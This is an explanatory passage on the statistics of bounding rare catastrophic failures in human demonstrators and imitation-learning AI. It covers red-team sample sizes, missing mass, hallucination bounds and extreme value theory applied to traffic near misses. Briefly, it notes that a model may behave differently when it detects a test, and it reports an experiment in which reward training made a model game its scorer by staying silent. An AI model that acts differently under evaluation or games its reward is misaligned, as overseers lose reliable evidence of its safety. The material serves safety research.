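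Choosing which trials to run can help when the trials differ in a known way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies how long developers should test a system before the chance of a new kind of failure is acceptably low. Its method lets testers oversample some tasks and reweight the results, as with the hazardous shifts earlier, if they know how common each task is in deployment relative to testing and this ratio has a fixed upper limit.

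Li and colleagues also prove that, under any valid stopping rule for this problem, the expected testing time can be arbitrarily long if the true chance of a new failure is only just below the acceptable level. Anna is an easy case because her rate of zero is as far below ε as possible. If the safe administrator's rate were ε/2, each clean shift would provide about half as much evidence, so reaching the same likelihood ratio would take about twice as many shifts.

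### Kaur's boundary for AI evaluations

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. It is a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company, and Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary. A recalculation reproduces the figures that come from its formulas, except for one rounding error in the third decimal place.

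Let p be an elevated rate of harmful output and rp an acceptable one, so that r = 0.5 means half the harm. Let n_max be the largest number of independent trials the evaluator can afford, and τ the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach. A clean result can meet this standard only if p is above

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / (n_max(1 − r)).

With r = 0 and τ = 0.05, this is the rule of three. With r = 0.5, an evaluator limited to 100,000 trials cannot even halve the odds of elevated risk when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur sets τ by comparing the harm of deploying a dangerous model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the odds start even and the first harm is 100 times the second, τ is 0.01. With r still at 0.5, meeting that threshold takes 915 clean trials when p is 1% and about 92,000 when p is 0.01%.

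Kaur compares eight evaluation suites with this boundary. If a model produces harmful output at a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep its chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. A model with this rate would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. For a rate of one in a million, the largest suite is more than 1,400 times too small.

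Comparing two models is harder. Even the largest suite has only a 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumes the harm rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite, so the audit is about sample size. Some of the suites aren't designed to provoke harm. XSTest, for example, uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much.

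In Kaur's analysis, a clean result carries as much evidence as a result with exactly one harmful output when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. The table gives the evidence at several elevated rates, each compared with half that rate.

| Elevated rate | Clean result | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for safety | 2.77 bits for safety |
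| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for safety | 0.88 bits for safety |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for safety | 0.63 bits for danger |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for safety | 0.96 bits for danger |

Kaur emphasises that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure when the elevated rate is 1%. This is correct, but at that rate both results are evidence of safety. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single failure suggests the safer model. A failure is evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean result is stronger evidence than such a failure only when the rate is above about 0.13%. At catastrophic rates, a failure is by far the stronger evidence. It never provides more than one bit in this comparison because even the acceptable model sometimes fails. If the comparison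 were with Anna, who never fails, one failure would be conclusive.

The limit changes if the evaluator uses a procedure that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose that a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. About 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would provide only 2.92 bits. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To estimate them, a laboratory would need to run the campaign against models already known to be dangerous or acceptable, and the estimates could mislead if the target model behaves differently when it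 detects a test. A sequence of a hundred prompts in which each depends on the last reply also counts as only one trial.

A failed campaign is evidence that the model isn't the kind of dangerous model used to measure the success rates. Bounding g from this evidence requires a further assumption about how often a model that resists such attacks would act catastrophically in ordinary use.

### Assumptions that would break the proof

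The proof works because Anna and Beth differ only in an event that almost never happens. One way to separate them is to grade every action on a severity scale, from a misnamed file to a lost database, and assume that mistakes become less frequent in a regular pattern as severity rises. Beth makes the same small mistakes as Anna, so a pattern that predicts Anna's rate of zero can't also predict Beth's lapses. The assumption therefore rules Beth out, and if the demonstrator is like Beth anyway, the estimated catastrophe rate will be too low.

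A prior belief can also provide most of the confidence. If experience elsewhere suggests that only one administrator in 1,000 is like Beth, then before reading any logs the company can be 99.9% confident that it hasn't hired someone like her. Ten thousand clean shifts barely change this figure, so its reliability depends mainly on the experience it came from.

Access to the model helps estimate the imitator's catastrophe rate, but not the demonstrator's. An engineer can read a program's code or see what probability a model gives to an action it has never taken, but she can't inspect Beth's mind. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) contrasts running a program on random inputs, which takes many runs when failures are rare, with symbolic reasoning about the program. Sampling still works where such reasoning is intractable, but its estimates for the inputs it covers have the usual statistical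 uncertainty.

Finally, the company may be able to stage the hazardous situations. If Beth lapses only when a backup has failed, which happens on one shift in 10,000, then an overall lapse rate of one in a million shifts means that she lapses on 1% of the shifts with a failed backup. About 300 staged failures without a lapse would then give 95% confidence that her overall rate is below one in a million, provided that she behaves the same way in staged failures as in real ones.

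## What an imitator learns about actions it never saw

Even if the company somehow learned that Anna's rate h was exactly zero, it would not know the rate g of an imitator trained on her records. What the imitator does with an action that never appears in the records depends largely on how its designers built it.

### An action missing from a familiar situation

In a simplified example, Anna has handled one kind of alert 10,000 times and could either compress the logs or delete the database. She compressed the logs every time. Plain behaviour cloning uses maximum likelihood, which sets each action's probability to its share of the record. Laplace smoothing first adds one imaginary observation of each action, and a common variant adds half an observation of each. The last column of the table gives the expected number of deletions if the imitator handles this alert a billion times.

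| Method | Probability of deletion | Value at n = 10,000 | Deletions in a billion alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace smoothing | 1/(n + 2) | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Add-one-half smoothing | 0.5/(n + 1) | about 1 in 20,000 | about 50,000 |
| Softmax network | positive, set by architecture and training | unknown without measurement | unknown without measurement |

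Designers have good reason to smooth, because a model that gives an action probability 0 incurs an infinite loss, −ln 0, if the action occurs. But the imaginary observations amount to a prior belief about Anna, and the result depends on how the designer lists her options. With 1,000 possible commands instead of two, Laplace smoothing would give the 999 unused commands a combined probability of about 9%.

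A neural network usually computes a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. If there are two actions and their scores differ by Δ, the less likely one has probability ε = 1/(1 + e^Δ). A gap of 9.2 gives a probability of one in 10,000, and a gap of 20.7 gives one in a billion.

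Training on Anna's record widens the gap Δ, but more and more slowly, because the derivative of the average loss with respect to Δ is −ε, and the probability ε shrinks as the gap widens. If Δ were a single adjustable number, ε would fall roughly in proportion to one over the number of training steps, so the final value of ε would depend on the learning rate and on when the engineer stopped training. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which would make ε stop falling at some positive value.

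None of these probabilities measures Anna's actual deletion rate. Maximum likelihood would also give Beth a deletion probability of 0 if her record happened to contain no deletions, so her imitator can be safer than she is. Laplace smoothing makes Anna's imitator more dangerous than Anna.

The engineer could forbid any action that never appears in a well-recorded situation. This is reasonable for a narrow job, but it also rules out rare actions that are valuable. If Anna rightly takes the server offline on a hunch about once in 50,000 alerts, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 records contain no example of it. The engineer can't tell from the records that this missing action is good and the other one terrible.

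### Why the training data cannot correct the error

If the model assigns probability ε to deleting the logs, each record of Anna compressing them adds −ln(1 − ε), or about ε, to the log loss that behaviour cloning minimises. Over all n records, the total loss is therefore about nε nats higher than it would be if ε were zero. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability of deletion, ε | Extra loss over 10,000 records | Deletions in a billion alerts |
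|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 nats | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 nat | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 nats | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 nats | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 nats | 1 |

The administrator compresses logs on 70% of alerts and deletes them on the other 30%. A model that put the split at 70.5% to 29.5% would lose about 0.6 nats over 10,000 records, six times as much as it would lose by assigning a one-in-100,000 chance to deleting the database. Because a network uses the same weights for many situations, a tiny improvement in how it fits common choices can outweigh any pressure to lower ε.

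Once ε is well below 1/n, the data have almost no influence on it. The loss is still lowest at zero, which is correct for Anna but wrong for Beth. Testing the model on another 10,000 clean records doesn't help much, since they would add only 0.1 nats to the total loss of a model with ε at one in 100,000.

Log loss also does not measure what safety requires. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average of ln(P/Q) when P generates the actions. Minimising log loss makes the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small. For Anna and an imitator that deletes the database with probability ε, this divergence is about ε. The divergence from the imitator to Anna is infinite, because the imitator sometimes deletes the database and Anna never does. Cohen and colleagues use a similar two-action example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to show that a small divergence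 from demonstrator to imitator puts no limit on the divergence in the other direction.

### Situations missing from the record

Besides lacking examples of some actions in familiar situations, an imitator will meet situations that its demonstrator never faced during recording. The total probability of these situations is called the missing mass of situations. If situation s has probability p(s), it is absent from n independent records with probability (1 − p(s))^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(s)(1 − p(s))^n over all situations.

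The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of records whose situation appears exactly once. In a log of 20 alerts, 11 might be for full log disks, five for mail queues, two for old snapshots, one for a runaway process and one for a broken mirror. Two of the 20 records are one-offs, so the estimate is 10%. This works because if we remove one record at random, its situation will be missing from the other 19 only if the record was a one-off, which has a probability of 2/20. Checking whether the next alert's situation is missing from the log is nearly the same test, with 20 records to compare against instead of 19.

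If no situation appears exactly once in the log, the estimated missing mass is zero, but the true missing mass may still be positive. A single situation with probability ε is absent from n records with probability (1 − ε)^n, the same formula as for Beth's lapses, so the limit of about 3/n applies to unseen situations too.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same situation. If the log records disk usage to two decimal places and lists every file, no two alerts are identical and the estimated missing mass is 100%. An engineer could reduce the estimate to almost zero by grouping the alerts into "disk nearly full" and "other", but then a night with a failed backup would be grouped with thousands of nights with a good one. Grouping assumes that the same actions are safe throughout each group, and the estimate is the same whether or not that's true.

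### A worst case for imitation

Rajaraman and colleagues constructed an example to show how much of the demonstrator's behaviour a learner can miss. One situation is very common, and each of the others has probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of demonstrations. With a million demonstrations and 1,000 situations, each of the 999 rare situations has a probability of about one in a million and a 37% chance of never appearing in the record. About 368 of them will therefore be absent. Their combined probability is about 368 in a million, more than 120 times the rule-of-three bound of three in a million.

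A situation adds the most to the expected missing mass when its probability p is 1/(n + 1), because p(1 − p)^n is largest there. More common situations will probably turn up in the record, and rarer ones seldom arise in use. Each situation can therefore add at most about 0.37/n, and 1,000 situations can add at most about 370/n.

In the example, the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, but that action was chosen at random, independently of the actions in other situations. The learner therefore can't use records of one situation to predict what the expert does in another. In an unseen situation it can only guess, and with two possible actions it is wrong half the time.

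In the original example, the learner gets no further reward in an episode after a wrong guess. If a wrong guess were a catastrophe instead, the demonstrator's rate h would be exactly zero. The imitator's rate g, averaged over the possible experts, would be at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per run, even if each run contained only one situation. That is about 184,000 catastrophes in a billion runs, whereas applying the demonstrator's 3/n bound to the imitator would predict at most 3,000. Longer episodes increase the imitator's rate because errors compound.

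Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, no algorithm improves on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For experts whose actions vary, they show that a learner that copies the observed frequencies in familiar situations and picks actions at random in the rest is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Letting the learner query the expert during its n training episodes doesn't improve the worst case, because it can query only about the situations it reaches.

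The result is more encouraging when we have a complete list of situations. Rajaraman and colleagues use a concentration bound that limits how far the missing mass can rise above its expected value. With a million demonstrations and a list of 1,000 situations, the bound gives 95% confidence that the missing mass is below about 0.065%, however the probabilities are distributed. But a server can be in far more than 1,000 states, so in practice someone has to group them first.

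### When generalisation helps

Real administrators don't choose their actions at random for each situation. If Anna's rule is never to delete a file without checking that a backup exists, a model that learns the rule will act correctly in all 368 unseen situations. But if every backup in the record succeeded, the rule "delete the largest old file" might also fit the record. Which rule the model learns depends on its design and any other data it has seen.

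A correct assumption can greatly reduce the error. Suppose the company knows that Anna follows exactly one of a million candidate rules. A rule that disagrees with hers on at least a fraction e of alerts matches all n records with probability at most (1 − e)^n. The chance that any such rule matches them all is at most 1,000,000 × (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 16.8/n. After a million demonstrations, the company can be 95% confident that every candidate that fits the whole record disagrees with Anna on at most 17 alerts in a million.

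This is far better than guessing in 368 cases out of a million, and it doesn't require a list of situations. But the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and it holds only if the mix of alerts stays the same and Anna's real rule is among the candidates.

### The same argument applied to false statements

Language models, which imitate written text, often state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used the Good–Turing estimate to explain why some of these errors would occur even if every training document were true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

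It requires the model to be calibrated. Roughly, this means that statements the model generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. When some facts are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to leave probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of those statements are true, and there are far more false ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. Under their simplest assumptions, with at least 99% probability,

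hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. The assumptions are that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last term mostly covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

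Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They also relate generating errors to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. When half the test statements are valid and half are random errors, a model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its error rate on this yes-or-no task, apart from correction terms. For an imitator, the corresponding task is to recognise which unfamiliar actions the demonstrator would reject.

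They argue that calibration follows from training on log loss. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have little such error. *Innovation* (2026) proves that if there is any missing mass, a calibrated model must give positive probability to some statement outside its training data. With high probability, a fixed fraction of the probability it gives to unseen statements must then fall on false ones.

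Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that hallucination is not inevitable, and they see no statistical reason for it on facts that appear repeatedly or follow a rule, such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would avoid all hallucination by giving up calibration. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know".

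The argument applies only partly to actions. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, but most of the things an administrator has never done might be harmless. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a well-fitted imitator will try unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't show how many of them would be catastrophic. It is also uninformative about very low rates. With a million documents, 7/√n is 0.7%, and the corresponding term in the later paper is almost 12%. The missing mass in the example with 1,000 situations was only 0.037%, so neither bound would rule out a rate of zero there.

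Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten evaluation suites they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A threshold of 99.9999%, which might suit potentially catastrophic actions, would make it 999,999 points. The model's confidence would also have to be accurate to about one in a million, and checking that would take millions of trials.

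### Bayesian imitators in novel situations

A learner that averages over hypotheses by Bayes' rule leaves some probability on actions that the demonstrator would never take. The proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrator with another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first failed backup, and completely different predictions afterward.

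The learner in the proof favours simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 more bits, the twin starts with about one-millionth of the original's weight. Until the event happens, both predict every record equally well, so this ratio is the same after a thousand clean shifts as after a billion. As the record grows, the simplest events that have never happened take more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

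An imitator that would show a harmful behaviour with probability one in a million in a rare situation becomes more dangerous if developers then train it to earn a reward, as they do with most chatbots. To keep the new policy close to human behaviour, they penalise its KL divergence from the imitator. Switching entirely to a behaviour that the imitator would show with probability p produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 nats for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. The penalty is finite for any positive probability, however small, and would be infinite only if the imitator gave the behaviour a probability of exactly zero, as Anna does.

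Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, playing both a teacher and a student in a conversation. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, and capped its total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and the scoring program gave silence a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. A 10-nat limit allows behaviour as rare as one in 22,000 under the original model. They think teachers keep silent like this in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations, though that is a guess about the training data.

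The GPT-3.5 judge preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons. The experiment produced silence, not a catastrophe, and covered only one model and one task. The theory also describes an idealised learner that no computer can run. The experiment does show that reward training can make a simple, unlikely behaviour common while staying within a fairly tight limit on divergence.

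### Imitators that ask for help

The best reply to these results is to let the imitator decline to act and ask a human, if one remains available after deployment. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, so an imitator that recognises each unseen situation needs to ask about it only once. About 368 answers would cover every situation missing from the record, and g would then be zero. Questions during training could not achieve this, because they stopped after n episodes.

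The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) needs no list of situations because it asks for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. The table gives a made-up example with two models, in which the imitator takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each action.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
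| Delete the logs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the database | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the human | – | – | 0.1 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.9, so the imitator asks the human the remaining 10% of the time. Suppose instead that the backup had failed, and that model A gave probability 1 to calling a colleague while model B gave probability 1 to deleting the largest file. Every minimum would then be zero, and the imitator would always ask the human. A Bayesian imitator that gave the two models equal weight would delete the file half the time.

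The imitator updates each model's weight by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true demonstrator's model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. The travel-agency simulation used 531,441 models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. With equal starting weights, that chance is at most about five in a billion.

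As long as the true model remains in the set, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. In theory, this also solves the problem with reward training, because a policy that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator stays within the same divergence of the demonstrator.

The guarantee is weaker when h is above zero, and at best the human's own mistakes remain. At a single step, the imitator might itself choose an action of probability q, or it might ask the human, who then takes that action with probability q, so the total probability is at most 2q. Over a longer run, Cohen and colleagues' general bound is too loose to use at realistic rates. Even with only two actions, a single step, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 unless the event's probability under the demonstrator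 is below about 10⁻⁴³.

Requests also take up the human's time. In the simulation, clients needed a recommendation at about three-eighths of the 32,768 steps. The imitator made 487 requests on average, so the human handled about 4% of the recommendations. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum, which implies that requests become rarer. The theorem still allows a request probability of 1/√t at step t, or about 63,000 requests over a billion steps. The proven upper bound on the sum for their simulation is around 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of the workload. Lowering α makes the imitator safer but keeps more models in the set, and they will disagree more often.

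This assumes that a human can answer before harm occurs, which is easier when a disk is nearly full than when a car is about to crash. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the demonstrator's true policy will often not be among the models. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough but don't prove it.

Nobody yet knows how to run the method at the scale of a modern language model, either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests training several models and comparing their predictions, but where catastrophes are possible, it hesitates to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Several networks trained on a log in which every backup succeeded might all learn to delete the largest old file. Their predictions would then match even on the first night without a backup, and the imitator would delete the database without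 asking anyone.

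## Extrapolating from near misses with extreme value theory

So far, we have used only whether each shift contained a catastrophe, but the logs also contain information about near misses. Suppose the servers keep a deleted file for an hour before erasing it permanently. On some shifts, an administrator deletes the only copy of a file, notices the mistake and restores the file with 40 minutes left. On a few shifts, she restores it with only four minutes left. A yes-or-no record counts both kinds of shift as catastrophe-free, while a severity score also measures how close each came to a permanent loss.

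The score is the least time left during the shift, in minutes, with the sign reversed so that larger numbers are worse. The two shifts score −40 and −4, and a score of 0 is a catastrophe. The senior engineer still decides which files are irreplaceable. The demonstrator's rate h is the probability that a shift's score reaches 0, and the company can try to estimate it from scores below 0. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists and insurers use for floods and large claims, provides formulas for extrapolating beyond the observed scores.

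### Block maxima

The older method divides the record into blocks, such as months, and keeps the worst score from each. Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, and a similar theorem covers maxima. If the worst score in a block, after shifting and rescaling, settles into any stable distribution as the blocks get longer, that distribution must have the form

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − b)/c]^(−1/ξ)).

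G(z) is the probability that the worst score in a block is at most z. The distribution has location b, scale c and shape ξ (xi), and it belongs to one of three families depending on whether ξ is negative, zero or positive.

| Shape ξ | Family | Upper tail | Distributions with such maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Weibull | Stops at a finite endpoint | Uniform |
| Zero | Gumbel | Falls off about exponentially | Normal, exponential |
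| Positive | Fréchet | Falls off as a power, with no endpoint | Pareto |

For catastrophes, the family matters more than anything else in the formula. If ξ is negative, the scores might never reach 0, but if ξ is positive, they reach it far more often than someone looking at the near misses would guess.

### Exceedances over a threshold

Block maxima waste data, because a month with three narrow escapes contributes only one of them. The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and use every score above it. For a severity x above u, the generalised Pareto tail is

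P(X > x) = ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

X is the score of one demonstration. ζ (zeta) is the probability that a score exceeds the threshold u, and the analyst estimates it by the share of demonstrations with scores above u. σ is the scale parameter, and when it is larger, scores above the threshold tend to exceed it by more. ξ is the same shape parameter as in the block-maxima formula. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζ exp(−(x − u)/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and the probability of a score beyond that point is zero.

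The justification is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. If the block maxima of the scores converge to one of the three families, the distribution of the excess x − u gets arbitrarily close to a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises towards the top of the range. Most continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition. A five-point severity scale fails it because the top score has a positive probability, so the engineer needs a finely graded measurement such as minutes. The usual fitting methods also require the shifts to be independent and share one distribution.

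The theorem describes a limit and does not give a value of u at which the approximation becomes good. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the implicit assumption that the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

The threshold u has to be high enough that ordinary shifts don't distort the fit, but low enough to leave sufficient scores. To choose it, analysts can plot the average excess over each possible threshold v. Where the formula holds and ξ is below 1, this average is (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), a straight line in v, so they look for the point above which the plot is roughly straight. They can also refit the formula at a series of thresholds and check that the estimate of ξ stops drifting. Both methods rely on judgement by eye and get noisy at high thresholds, where there are few scores.

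### A worked example

Suppose the company has 10,000 clean demonstrations and sets the threshold at ten minutes left, so u = −10. The administrator came closer than that in 100 of the demonstrations, so ζ = 0.01. The fitted scale σ is one minute. A catastrophe lies ten minutes past the threshold, at x − u = 10. The table compares three values of ξ. Its second and third columns give the expected number of the 100 near misses that are at least as close as each column specifies.

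| ξ | Under 8 minutes left | Under 5 minutes left | Catastrophe probability per shift | Expected in a billion shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 450 |
| 0.2 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 41,000 |

The three curves predict similar near-miss rates but very different catastrophe rates. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or roughly 0.1 here. If the true ξ were zero, about 95% of such records would give an estimate between −0.2 and 0.2, a range that includes the values of ξ in all three rows. We can therefore barely distinguish, from this record, a demonstrator who can't cause a catastrophe from one who would cause 41,000 in a billion shifts.

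Still, the worst row of the table gives 41 in a million, well below the bound of 300 in a million that the rule of three gives for 10,000 clean demonstrations. The improvement comes from assuming that the tail keeps its shape for ten minutes past the threshold, although the closest of 100 near misses would typically be only about five minutes past it.

More data narrows the range slowly. Cutting the standard error of ξ to 0.01 takes 10,000 exceedances, or a million demonstrations at the same threshold. With σ held at one minute, values of ξ within two standard errors of zero would then give between 0.14 and 1.1 catastrophes per million shifts. If none of those million demonstrations contains a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million without any assumption about the tail.

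Extrapolation is much more stable over a short distance. If a catastrophe lay only three minutes past the threshold, the three values of ξ would give rates of about 280, 500 and 950 per million. But at those rates, 10,000 shifts would probably have contained several catastrophes already, so the method is most dependable when the record is almost long enough to contain the event.

### Tests on drivers

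Driving data can test the method because cars often pass close to one another and the police count the crashes. Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko, engineers at Purdue University, applied the method to road junctions in the early 2000s. For *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, they filmed signalised junctions in Indiana for eight hours each. They measured the time gap between one car leaving a spot and a crossing car reaching it, where a gap of zero or less means a right-angle crash. They kept up to three of the shortest gaps from each 15-minute period and fitted the block-maxima formula to them, adjusting it for how busy each period was.

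They dropped four junctions that had too few short gaps and predicted the number of daytime crashes at the other 12 over four years, extrapolating to about 2,200 times the filmed period. They used no crash records in the fit. The table shows five of the junctions.

| Junction | Crashes in four years | Predicted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most crashes | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| Second-highest count of short gaps for a usable prediction | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
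| Closest prediction among busy sites | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| Rain during filming | 7 | 0 | 0 to under 0.001 |
| Queues backing up across the junction | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |

The interval contained the actual count at nine of the 12 junctions, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because an interval can run from 0 to 850. At the other three, the model predicted no crashes, with an upper limit of 0.002 or less, but the police had recorded one, three and seven. The uncertainty in ξ matches that in the worked example. At the junction with 18 crashes, 96 extreme values gave an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.11.

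Songchitruksa and Tarko call the relationship between predictions and crashes promising, and report a correlation of 0.93 once they exclude the junction with the queues. Much of that correlation comes from one junction, which had 18 crashes. Without it, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.64. They attribute the wide intervals mainly to the short filming time, and their simulations suggest that a few weeks of observation would give intervals as narrow as those from three years of crash counts.

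Later tests have had mixed results. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compared block maxima with the threshold method on 4,189 lane changes. The threshold method did better, but *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes the prediction error in that work as relatively high. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that when the analyst used only one measure of closeness, the performance of both methods depended on which measure it was.

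The closest agreement may be in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, which predicted a 0.334% chance of a rear-end collision among drivers following closely after a pass. The observed rate was 0.405%, but this came from only two collisions in 494 observations, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.05% to 1.5%. The prediction's own interval was only 0.317% to 0.340%, because the model was a Gumbel distribution, which assumes ξ is zero and so excludes the largest source of uncertainty in the worked example.

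In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) replaced the filmed drivers with a model that imitates human driving, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They simulated five junctions in Leeds, with five one-hour runs of each. For each near miss they recorded the shortest time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles kept their speed and direction. They fitted a generalised Pareto tail to these times and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023. The table gives annual crashes at four of the junctions.

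| Junction | Police records | Near misses, average of five fits | Near misses, one pooled fit | The model's own simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| D | 2.67 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

When they fitted the five hours separately and averaged the predictions, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals around the police figures. A standard rule-based driving model gave only zero or invalid predictions, so it evidently matters that the near misses are realistic. But the intervals are wide, because the police recorded only one to eight crashes per junction in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

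How the data were combined also made a large difference. Pooling the five hours into one fit changed the prediction at junction B from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, and only three of the five junctions stayed within their intervals. The annual figures also treat every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, and the formula as printed leaves out the number of near misses per hour, so some of the agreement may be luck.

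### What counts as a near miss

McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, note that near-crashes are hard to define and their severity is hard to rate because there is no impact to measure. The people who pick near-crashes out of long recordings can also bias the sample. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) used extreme value statistics to look for such bias in the 100-car study, a large project that recorded ordinary driving. Both methods it used showed a severe discrepancy involving near-crashes in which the recorded car was about to hit the one in front.

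*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* is more favourable. It compared near-crashes, which trained raters had graded for severity, with real crashes and concluded that near-crashes are a practical and validated alternative for studying crash risk. The two findings are compatible because near-crashes can share causes with crashes, and so help to show which conditions are dangerous, even if their severities don't match those of crashes closely enough to estimate a crash rate.

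The server company has the same difficulty. The number of minutes left before a file is erased is an objective measure, but it leaves out how much the file mattered and whether the administrator was already on her way to restore it. If the engineer instead rates each shift by impression, the shape of the tail will depend partly on how she uses the rating scale.

### When the tail is misleading

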